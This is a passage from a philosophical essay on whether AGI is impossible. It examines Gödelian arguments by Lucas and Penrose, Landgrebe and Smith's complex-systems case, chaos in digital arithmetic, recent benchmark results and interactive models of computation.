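5. So the person can do something the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Building in a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences doesn't help either, because the machine with the routine also corresponds to a formal system with its own Gödel sentence.

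Turing had already considered this kind of argument in 1950, and replied that finding a question one machine cannot answer is only a petty triumph, since another machine could answer it. Lucas answers that the issue is whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, moves first by naming a particular machine, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do. He admits that the question the machine fails to answer is trivial.

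That admission matters for AGI because a machine that could do everything people can except endorse one extremely long sentence about its own workings would count as AGI on any ordinary definition. Lucas also allows that engineers might one day build something complex enough to have a mind of its own and answer the Gödel question correctly, though he would no longer call it a machine.

The disputed step is premise 4. Gödel's theorem establishes only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can work that out too. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent. This is plausible for a small system like PA. But a system that captured all of someone's reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees no reason to think that people could tell whether it is consistent just by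 examining it.

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, argues that Lucas uses "proof" in two senses. The theorem shows that the machine, which Benacerraf calls Maud, can't derive its Gödel sentence from its own axioms by its own rules. But Lucas can't do that either, because no such derivation exists. At most he can give an informal argument for the sentence, and it isn't clear that the theorem stops machines from doing the same. More generally, Benacerraf argues that no philosophical conclusion follows from Gödel's theorems without philosophical premises. The theorems typically show that several views can't all be true, and deciding which to give up takes further argument.

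Lucas later tried to shift the burden of proof. Feferman reports that Lucas relied on the mechanist who proposes a machine as a model of the mind to vouch for its consistency. This works against someone who proposes a particular machine and vouches for it, but not against someone who thinks the mind is some machine without claiming to know which.

### Could the machine make mistakes?

Premise 2 is also open to doubt. In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that the theorems come close to showing that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent, but leave open how intelligent a fallible machine could be. People make mistakes in mathematics, so a machine that models them should too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them.

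Lucas replies that human inconsistencies are more like occasional malfunctions than rules of operation. In standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a machine working from an inconsistent system could prove anything. People don't assert just anything, and when they notice a contradiction they try to remove it. He concludes that people can reasonably assert their own consistency, apart from their mistakes. Penrose (1996) similarly distinguishes individual mathematicians from an ideal of correct proof. He argues that errors are correctable, and that correcting them presupposes a standard mathematicians can perceive.

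People don't seem to be hopelessly inconsistent, but knowing that they correct the errors they find doesn't prove that no contradiction remains.

The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas answers that if the machine follows rules in doing this, he can apply Gödel's method to it as before. But Gödel's theorem applies only if a program can list the system's theorems. Rogers's machine may withdraw an axiom at any time, and nothing marks when an axiom has become permanent, so there may be no program that lists only the axioms it keeps for good.

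### Penrose's two versions

Penrose's 1989 argument was close to Lucas's but put more weight on how mathematicians become convinced of things:

1. Suppose that mathematicians decide what is true by following some algorithm.
2. They accept a proof only if they can see that each step is right, so they would not rely on an algorithm whose soundness they could not see. (An algorithm is sound if everything it endorses is true.)
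3. If they can see that the algorithm is sound, they can see that its Gödel sentence is true.
4. The algorithm cannot establish that sentence, so it is not what they were following after all.

In 1994 Penrose gave a more careful version of the conclusion, that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound algorithm to find out what is true. Chalmers accepts this but denies that it threatens AI, since mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without knowing that it is sound. Penrose thinks this far-fetched. Chalmers replies that Penrose is picturing a tidy list of axioms and rules, when the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. One can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. Each step of a written proof can be obvious even though the brain process that recognises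 this is far too complex to grasp as a whole.

Penrose also doubts that natural selection, or engineers, could have produced such an algorithm, because our ancestors never needed mathematics that goes beyond the axioms of set theory. He thinks evolution favoured a general, non-computational capacity to understand, and looks for its source in new physics. But his opponents can also appeal to a general capacity for reasoning, which could have evolved for other purposes and still be computable.

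*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument, which Chalmers considers much stronger. It doesn't require anyone to inspect a system and see that it is sound. In the form that Penrose later gave it, a mathematician reasons about a formal system F as follows:

1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof available to me. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the supposition, F′ is sound too.
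3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true if I am F, and whatever I can work out from that supposition should be within the reach of F′.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers blames the claim to know that one's own methods are sound, from which he derives a contradiction without assuming that the thinker is a machine. His thinker can do arithmetic, draws obvious conclusions, knows what it believes, and is certain that it is consistent. Gödel's construction gives a sentence G equivalent to "I do not believe G". The thinker can reason, "If I believed G, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I don't, because G is equivalent to my not believing it. So I would be inconsistent. But I am consistent, so I don't believe G, and therefore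 G is true." The thinker now believes G and has contradicted itself. The argument works equally well for a thinker that no computer could simulate, so Chalmers thinks Penrose was wrong to blame the contradiction on the supposition that he is F.

Penrose answers that a thinker can safely trust itself if it asserts only that particular Turing machines never halt. He imagines an oracle that asserts all the true claims of this kind and no others. It can believe in its own soundness without contradiction because it never has to assert Chalmers's sentence G. Penrose regards everything else as internal musing. But the new argument depends on that musing to get from "I am F" to the soundness of F′, and this reasoning also needs rules that don't lead to paradox.

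Logicians have had difficulty making Penrose's new argument consistent. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that it seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either break the argument or add further presuppositions. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy yields a sound argument, but he finds the result intuitively implausible.

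### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel's own conclusion was weaker. He argued in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that the human mind could never solve by any proof, or both.

Suppose an idealised mathematician can prove exactly the theorems of some formal system F, and that all of these theorems are true. Then F is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the sentence stating this has no proof in F. So the mathematician cannot prove the sentence, and cannot disprove it either, because it is true. Anyone who denies that such unsolvable problems exist must therefore deny that any such F matches the mathematician.

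Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines but did not think he had proved it. Feferman points out that Gödel even granted, in a footnote, that brain science might one day establish with empirical certainty that the brain is a Turing machine and explains all mental phenomena.

Koellner makes the dispute precise by writing down assumptions about three things: what a formal system can prove, what an idealised mind can prove, and what is true. He is deliberately generous to Lucas and Penrose. The idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. It knows whatever follows from what it knows, it is never wrong, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it does. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem on these assumptions. Three versions of the claim that the mind is a machine fare differently:

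| Claim | Consistent with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the idealised mind can prove | Yes (William Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind knows that some Turing machine does so | Yes (Timothy Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the idealised mind knows to do so | No (Reinhardt) |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. Someone can know that one of a thousand lottery tickets has won without knowing which one. Likewise, these assumptions allow a mind to know that it is a Turing machine, but not to know which one. Koellner thinks this distinction may have misled Lucas and Penrose. They had a good argument against the claim in the third row and took it to refute the one in the first.

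The results show that these assumptions alone can't refute the idea that the mind is a machine, though they don't show that the idea is true. Koellner finds it hard to see what further assumption Lucas or the early Penrose was relying on. One candidate would be that an idealised mind can tell, for *every* formal system, whether it is consistent. But such a mind would have an oracle for the halting problem, which no Turing machine can solve, so the argument would assume its conclusion.

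Gödel hoped that a solution to the paradoxes about truth would one day yield a clear proof that minds are not machines. Penrose's new argument is an attempt of roughly that kind. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that the argument requires notions of truth and provability that can apply to sentences about truth and provability. He sets up a natural system with such notions, in which Gödel's disjunction is also provable.

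In *Satan stultified*, a reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (1968) answers the idea that people are machines without knowing which. He insists that he never offered a direct proof, only a method for refuting any particular machine that a mechanist puts forward. He thinks that if the mechanist won't name a machine, the position has no content. This seems wrong. Feferman compares the case with sight and hearing. We have convincing evidence that both can be fully explained in neurological and physical terms, though nobody will ever write out a complete and perfect description of how they work. The claim that the mind is some machine could be well supported in the same way.

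Feferman also questions whether the argument should be about the set of everything a mind could ever prove. No mathematician or community of mathematicians will produce an infinite list of theorems. A mechanist should instead want to explain how people arrive at proofs. He tentatively suggests that mathematical thought might be mechanical in that a finite number of principles govern all of it, but free in that its vocabulary remains open. For example, the principle of induction would hold for any property that anyone ever defines, whereas an ordinary formal system fixes its language in advance.

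In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, his review of the 1994 book, Feferman calls a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but adds that Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem did nothing to strengthen his opinion.

### Bringsjord's case that people hypercompute

The computer scientist and philosopher Selmer Bringsjord goes further than Lucas. He holds that human minds hypercompute, meaning they compute functions no Turing machine can. In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, Bringsjord (2009) divides the evidence into abstract and empirical, and refers to two earlier papers for the abstract evidence.

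The first paper, written with Konstantine Arkoudas in 2004, gives a modal argument, one about possibility and necessity. In outline, it is possible for a human mind to solve the halting problem, for instance by working faster and faster until it has finished infinitely many steps. No Turing machine could possibly solve it. If a mind were a Turing machine, it would have to be one in every possible situation, so minds are not Turing machines. But a laptop could also, in this very thin sense of "possible", work faster and faster until it had finished infinitely many steps, and nobody would conclude that laptops already hypercompute. A mathematical Turing machine has its limits necessarily, but a physical thing that behaves like one might have behaved differently.

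The second paper, from 2006, uses the busy beaver problem. Its main premise is that if people can find the busy beaver value for machines with n states, they can eventually find it for n + 1. People have already found the first few values, so the premise would imply that they can find them all, which no Turing machine can do. But the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, are not enough to prove the value for 748 states. The premise therefore assumes that people will always discover the new axioms they need and recognise them as correct. This assumption is at least as doubtful as Lucas's premise 4, for the same reason.

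The empirical evidence is that a prediction by René Descartes still stood as of 2009. Descartes gave two tests for telling a machine from a person. He predicted that a machine could never use language to express thoughts as people do. He also predicted that a machine would always fail at some tasks, however well it did others, because reason is "a universal instrument" and each of a machine's parts is suited to a particular task. Bringsjord adds that mathematicians reason about functions that no Turing machine can compute.

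The first test no longer separates people from machines by their behaviour, since language models reply sensibly to almost anything. The result of the second is less clear. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the benchmark's real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Machines still fail at many things that people can do, but a gap closing this quickly is poor evidence of a permanent barrier. Even a lasting gap would not be evidence of hypercomputation in particular, because a machine may fail at a freelance project due to poor training or a short memory, and nothing suggests that the project involves an uncomputable function.

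A person or a program can reason about an uncomputable function without being able to compute it. The proof that no program solves the halting problem is a page of ordinary text. Coq, a proof-checking program, has verified a proof of the fifth value of the uncomputable busy beaver function.

### The machine-made proofs of 2026

Lucas, Penrose and Bringsjord all expected machines to fall short in mathematics, where AI systems made some of their most striking advances in late 2026. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the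 proof is checked in Lean*.

In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. On the 23rd, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The result implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate a matrix's permanent, a close relative of its determinant, grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Both proofs have Lean versions.

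These results count against some of the beliefs that made the Gödelian argument attractive. In his 1995 review, Feferman observed that mathematicians find proofs through a combination of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, rather than by running through all possible derivations. He thought that machines could not share the understanding this takes. Whether or not the new systems understand anything, they also find proofs without trying every derivation.

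The Riemann hypothesis is also Koellner's example of how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. PA with the hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. No human mathematician had been able to determine whether this system was consistent, but the question has now been answered with the help of a machine.

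But the proofs don't refute Lucas, who accepted from the start that machines could match any particular piece of human thinking and surpass people at much of it. He claims that for each machine there is something it can never do. No list of successes can disprove that, because for any finite list of proofs, some Turing machine can produce it. The proofs that Lean has checked also all follow from Lean's own axioms and rules, so a program that printed every consequence of those rules would eventually have reached them, after an absurdly long time. They therefore don't show a machine going beyond a fixed formal system. Most human mathematics doesn't go beyond one either, and Feferman notes that logicians can carry out the bulk of everyday mathematics in quite weak systems. The published work of people and machines therefore includes hardly any of the mathematics on which, according to the Gödelian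 argument, they differ.

To use that argument against OpenAI's model, someone would have to specify the formal system that generates everything the model would ever assert, and know that this system is consistent. The sign error suggests that the model's unchecked output is not reliably true. The model is the kind of fallible mathematical machine Turing had in mind, and despite its mistakes it has solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

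## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled

The Gödelian argument depends on there being a problem that people can solve and no Turing machine can. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible even if there is no such problem. They make this argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), and it comes from their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They reason that computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, but people are complex systems, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system. They conclude that no computer will ever reproduce what people do.

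### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, takes seven features of complex systems from their book, all of which living things generally have.

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolution | The system's parts and boundaries change over time |
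| Element-dependent interactions | Different parts interact in different ways, and a part can change its function |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act at once |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the possible states do not predict the system's actual path |
| Drivenness | An outside source of energy keeps the system from settling down |
| Context dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting |
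| Chaos | Small differences at the start can become large ones later |

Engineers can sometimes model a system that has only one of these features. Three bodies that attract one another can move chaotically, and no general formula gives their paths. But NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres wide, seven million miles from Earth, because approximations were good enough. Simon thinks the weather and the stock market are harder to model because they are open systems, which constantly interact with their surroundings and have parts that keep changing.

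In the book's terms, a model is adequate if its errors are too small to matter for its purpose, and synoptic if someone could use it to build the system or imitate its behaviour. The purpose determines how demanding these requirements are, and much of the dispute depends on what purpose AGI would serve.

### Ergodicity and a losing bet

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same averages as looking at all possible cases at once. For example, over a long time, a molecule in an idealised bottle of water at rest spends equal time in equal-sized parts of the bottle.

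To state this exactly, let T be the rule that moves a system one step forward without changing the overall probabilities of its states. The system is ergodic if every set of states that T never enters or leaves has probability 0 or 1, so the system does not split into separate regions. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that for almost every starting state x and any quantity f with a finite average E[f],

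(f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)) / n → E[f] as n grows.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. The two factors average 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

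Suppose many players start with $100 each. After two rounds, about a quarter of them have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, although three quarters of the players have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. The average is high because a few players have been extremely lucky.

Machine learning has a related weakness. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples. The usual reason to expect small errors on new examples is that they come from the same probability distribution. According to Landgrebe and Smith, they never do when the examples involve people and their surroundings, which are non-ergodic, so good results in training don't guarantee good results on new examples.

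But the gamble is easy to model, even though it is non-ergodic. A program of a few lines can simulate it, and a short calculation shows that a player has a 14% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. They therefore need a stronger premise than non-ergodicity, which is that human life changes in ways no learner could pick up from the past. It is also not enough that a learner has no guarantee of success in new conditions. Someone who learned to drive in one city has no guarantee of driving safely in another, but most people do.

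### Missing models, not uncomputable dynamics

It is easy to mistake this for another claim that minds do something uncomputable. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify a version of the argument about consciousness in that way. But Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not consider a complex system's dynamics uncomputable once someone knows them. In their view, nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions. (They blur the point elsewhere in the paper by calling processes that cannot be modelled "not computable".)

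If we lack a model of human intelligence, a machine more powerful than a Turing machine would not help, because it would have no model to run either. The argument is also compatible with the lookup-table argument that some program does everything a given person would do in a lifetime, since such a program is no help if nobody can find it.

Two theoretical replies are meant to show that a suitable program is achievable. The first uses universal approximation theorems. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved that a neural network with a single, sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any desired accuracy. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network could represent it.

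Landgrebe and Smith make three objections to the theorems. The theorems do not show that training on finite data would find the right network. They cover only bounded regions, but natural systems have open and shifting ones. They also assume a fixed function, but people's responses keep changing.

Only the first objection seems strong. Eyes and ears respond to a bounded range of signals. A person's changing responses also become a fixed function if the input includes the person's whole history so far. But these theorems show that a network exists without supplying it, so they do not refute the claim about missing models.

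The other reply appeals to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, proposed by the physicist David Deutsch in 1985, which states that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. The principle is related to the physical Church–Turing thesis, but it covers simulating systems as well as computing functions. An ordinary Turing machine cannot simulate quantum systems in Deutsch's strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. The brain is a physical system, so on this principle a quantum computer could simulate it.

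Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that a simulation needs starting data. In quantum mechanics, a closed system evolves according to the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H describes the system's energy, t is time and ħ is a constant of nature. To use this for a brain, someone would have to specify H and the initial state for about 10²⁶ particles and for the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that. This is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain particle by particle, but AI developers don't build their systems by copying brains this way.

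Their last answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not provide a predictive model of an open environment. That is true, but the original brain also follows only one path. If the person copes without such a model, an exact simulation with the same senses and body would cope just as well.

### Does coping require a model?

Simon reconstructs a central line of thought as follows:

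1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
2. People cope with such systems.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by having such models.
4. So brains are not computers.

Simon accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but says the word "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model would, people do not cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market. If coping only means getting by like this, the second premise is true but the third is doubtful, because a computer can follow rules of thumb too.

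Landgrebe and Smith have disowned this version of their argument and agreed that it is flawed. However, their new paper contains a similar idea. They argue that the brain responds adequately and without any preparation to non-ergodic processes, which nobody can model mathematically, and they call this ability intelligence. But if brains can manage without a mathematical model of their surroundings, it is unclear why machines would need one.

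Machines often work without predicting the conditions they will face. Simon mentions the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. The governor contains no forecast of how heavily people will load the engine. An engineer needs to understand the governor, but doesn't need a complete model of everything it will respond to.

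A second reconstruction is that the brain is too complex to model, so nobody can emulate it in software. Simon replies that this is plausible for an exact copy of one person, just as nobody can predict the exact path of one hurricane. But a program can simulate a typical hurricane, and AGI would only have to be an example of human-level intelligence, not a replica of a particular person. Simon compares AGI to early digital drum machines, which could not capture every nuance of a human drummer but were still good enough to make music.

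Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, raises the more basic problem that Landgrebe and Smith's evidence supports only the claim that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems. Their comparison of AGI to a perpetual motion machine requires the stronger claim that no mathematics ever could. Rapaport finds no proof of this in their book like that of the halting theorem. The book cites the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg against the prospect of a revolution in mathematics, and Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

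Rapaport also doubts that AGI requires an accurate model of the brain or the world, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car should count as a success if it has fewer serious ones. Every model leaves things out, and often has to if it is to be useful. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would have more information but fly no better.

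Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever demanded a perfect emulation. They think nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even how a foraging parrot masters a new situation. But they also describe language models as partial models of a complex system, and say these models get syntax mostly right. Since they accept partial models, they need to explain why such models can't improve enough to match people across a wide range of tasks. The features in the table make perfect prediction unlikely, but they do not show where improvement has to stop.

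### Unlisted uses and unspoken knowledge

Human intelligence may be impossible to model because people notice opportunities that no designer thought of. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022) make this argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. An engine block, for example, can serve as a paperweight or crack open a coconut. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce the rest from the ones they know. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman hold that an algorithm works within a set of possibilities that its designer has fixed, so it cannot find genuinely new uses as organisms do.

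The lack of a complete list doesn't mean that a program cannot find new items. People can use a fixed alphabet of 26 letters to write books that nobody has thought of yet. Similarly, a robot might combine a few basic movements, try the combinations on the objects around it and remember what worked. It could discover that engine blocks crack coconuts even if its programmers had never thought of that.

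The argument is stronger against a robot that can describe objects only by a short list of properties, which may leave out weight or hardness. But a network that learns from camera images starts with millions of brightness values and can learn for itself which differences matter. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also link the ability to find uses for objects to an organism's need to stay alive, which gives it goals of its own. That raises a question about where a machine's goals would come from, not about what it could compute.

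The computer scientist Peter Denning bases a similar conclusion on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. According to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*, he identifies five areas of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. For example, a virtuoso violinist can play beautifully but cannot tell a pupil how. A computer needs its data and instructions in a physical code, and Denning thinks tacit knowledge resists encoding.

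Denning's best evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which Denning thought were still not enough to turn computer programs into experts. This is a good argument against building AGI by writing down what people know. But neural networks learn from examples, and people can produce examples of things they cannot explain. For instance, people can label pictures of dogs without explaining how they recognise a dog. In *The Tyranny of Tacit Knowledge* (2005), Fenstermacher points out that knowledge may have a formal representation even if people cannot state it.

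An article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, even criticizes AI for a "singular focus on learning tacit knowledge from data" and for neglecting explicit knowledge. Denning himself predicts that neural networks will develop their own tacit knowledge that people cannot understand. If so, a computer can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words. Denning could still be right that knowing how it feels to play the violin requires a body, but that would not settle whether a machine needs such knowledge to achieve a wide range of goals.

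### Chaos on a digital computer

Another argument is that digital computers would run even a correct model inaccurately. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, points out that brains are full of chaotic processes and that digital computers can badly misrepresent even a very simple one. The paper is mainly about consciousness, but the same argument would apply to intelligence if intelligence depended on reproducing such processes accurately.

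The doubling map is a simple example. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Applying the map repeatedly, starting from 0.1, should give 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and then the same four numbers forever. The table shows what happens in the 64-bit arithmetic that most scientific software uses.

| Doublings | Correct value | Computer's value |
|---|---|---|
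| 40 | 0.6 | 0.6000061 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.40625 |
| 52 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| 53 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 54 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 56 | 0.6 | 0 |

The computer works in binary, where 0.1 has infinitely many digits, so it stores a nearby number that is too large by about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Every doubling also doubles that error. Doubling moves all the binary digits one place to the left, and subtracting 1 removes any digit that has crossed the point. After 55 doublings the stored number has run out of digits, and the sequence remains at 0. *When Chaos Meets Computers* (Li, 2018) shows that the computer makes no rounding errors during the doublings, and that a random starting number takes about 53 steps on average to reach 0.

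One remedy is to store more digits. Each extra binary digit gives one more correct step, so a thousand correct steps require only slightly more than a thousand digits. Highfield objects that extra digits do not cure the problem, which is true if the number of digits is fixed and the computer runs for ever. But no brain runs for ever, and a Turing machine has an unlimited tape, so it can use as many digits as a given run requires. More simply, for this starting number, a program can store the fraction 1/10 and calculate 2/10, 4/10, 8/10, 6/10 and so on without error. The failure in the table is due to a common way of storing numbers, and other digital methods avoid it.

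Computing with more digits would not help predict a real chaotic system if the starting measurement was too crude. Analogue devices have the same difficulty. A device accurate to one part in a million loses the correct path of the doubling map after about 20 steps. Brains are noisy too, so human intelligence probably does not depend on following one exact chaotic path.

Modelling human intelligence might still depend on getting the averages right. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) show in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* that averages from chaotic simulations can also be wrong. They tested four chaotic maps at every precision from 1 to 24 significant binary digits. One was the logistic map, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x). With 24 digits, it starts with about a billion possible values, and fewer than a million remain after 100 steps. With 11 digits, 125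 remain, and with 4 digits, two remain.

As different paths merge, averages can drift from their correct values, so a longer run may give a worse answer. Randomising the direction of rounding helps only in some cases. Ah-Weng and Coveney see their results as another reason to combine many shorter runs. Lower precision often makes the averages go wrong sooner, which matters because AI hardware increasingly uses low-precision arithmetic.

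Higher precision can delay this problem considerably. Computed paths of the Gauss map, another chaotic rule, all end in repeating cycles because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. According to *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025), the length of the longest cycle grows with the square root of the number of available values, so 20 extra binary digits make it about a thousand times longer. These results are a good reason to check simulations carefully, but they don't suggest that digital computers cannot be intelligent.

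### Benchmarks and tests that are harder to contaminate

AI systems' performance is also evidence about how far partial models can go. Landgrebe and Smith discount much of this evidence because developers train models on public data that may include a test's questions and answers. Their example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults on which leading models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and finding material flaws in 59.4% of them. Several developers' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions.

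Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that is not public, when the benchmark came out. Landgrebe and Smith concede that some of the difference reflects harder tasks, and that a flawed test doesn't show that machines lack the ability it was supposed to measure. But they predict that tests with continually renewed, non-ergodic data will provide evidence that machines won't become intelligent.

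Forecasting contests come close to such a test. The answers do not exist when people write the questions, so no training data can contain them, and many questions concern politics or economics, which are complex systems. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

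Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) describes a separate comparison on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but had been 20 points a year before that.

These results count against the prediction. The bots matched the professionals without an adequate model of world politics, which the professionals also lack. But forecasting is only one skill, and its questions come with clear wording and a deadline, while people often have to work out which question to ask.

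Paid work is a broader test. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. That month, Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Memorised answers help less here than on a test with an answer key, because the agent has to produce finished work.

Even the best agent still fails on most of the projects. The index also leaves out physical work, and Landgrebe and Smith consider practical intelligence out of reach because nobody could collect the training data for it. But such a rapid rise is hard to explain if the projects require the kind of adaptation that Landgrebe and Smith believe no model can capture. If the projects don't require it, people do much skilled work without it.

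## Interactive models of computation

In the usual account, a Turing machine starts with its whole input on the tape, whereas people and much ordinary software keep receiving new input. The computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin argue that this makes interactive systems more powerful than Turing machines. If they are right, the standard theory of computation leaves out something any AGI would need, because an agent has to respond to events it could not foresee.

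Wegner (1997), in *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms*, claimed that no Turing machine can reproduce the behaviour of an interaction machine. A Turing machine's input is a finite string written in advance. However long that string is, the other party to an interaction can always add something it does not include.

Goldin and Wegner (2002), in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, give the example of a car that has to drive itself home from work. If the car had to calculate all its movements before setting off, its input would have to cover every pothole and grain of sand, the weather, and the movements of every pedestrian and driver along the way. Goldin and Wegner think only a fatalist could believe that such an input exists. But a car with a camera can get home by steering in response to what the camera records. They conclude that interaction can solve problems that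 no algorithm can.

### Persistent Turing machines

To make the claim precise, Goldin, Smolka and Wegner (2001) defined the persistent Turing machine in *Turing Machines, Transition Systems, and Interaction*. It has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape, and it runs in rounds:

1. The environment puts an input x on the input tape.
2. The machine calculates like an ordinary Turing machine, using x and whatever is already on the work tape, w.
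3. It finishes the round with an output y on the output tape and new contents w′ on the work tape.
4. The next round begins with a new input and a blank output tape, but w′ stays on the work tape.

The definition allows machines that sometimes have several possible next steps. If a machine never has more than one, a single rule f(x, w) = (y, w′) describes it completely. If a round never finishes, the machine produces no more outputs.

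An answering machine is a simple example. Erkens takes it, in *The Turing machine model extended with interaction*, from the 2004 journal version of the paper by Goldin, Smolka and colleagues. The machine accepts three commands. "Record" adds a message to the work tape, "play" outputs everything on the work tape, and "erase" wipes it. If A and B are two messages, a session might go as follows.

| Round | Input | Work tape before | Output | Work tape after |
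|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | record A | empty | ok | A |
| 2 | play | A | A | A |
| 3 | record B | A | ok | AB |
| 4 | play | AB | AB | AB |
| 5 | erase | AB | done | empty |
| 6 | play | empty | nothing | empty |

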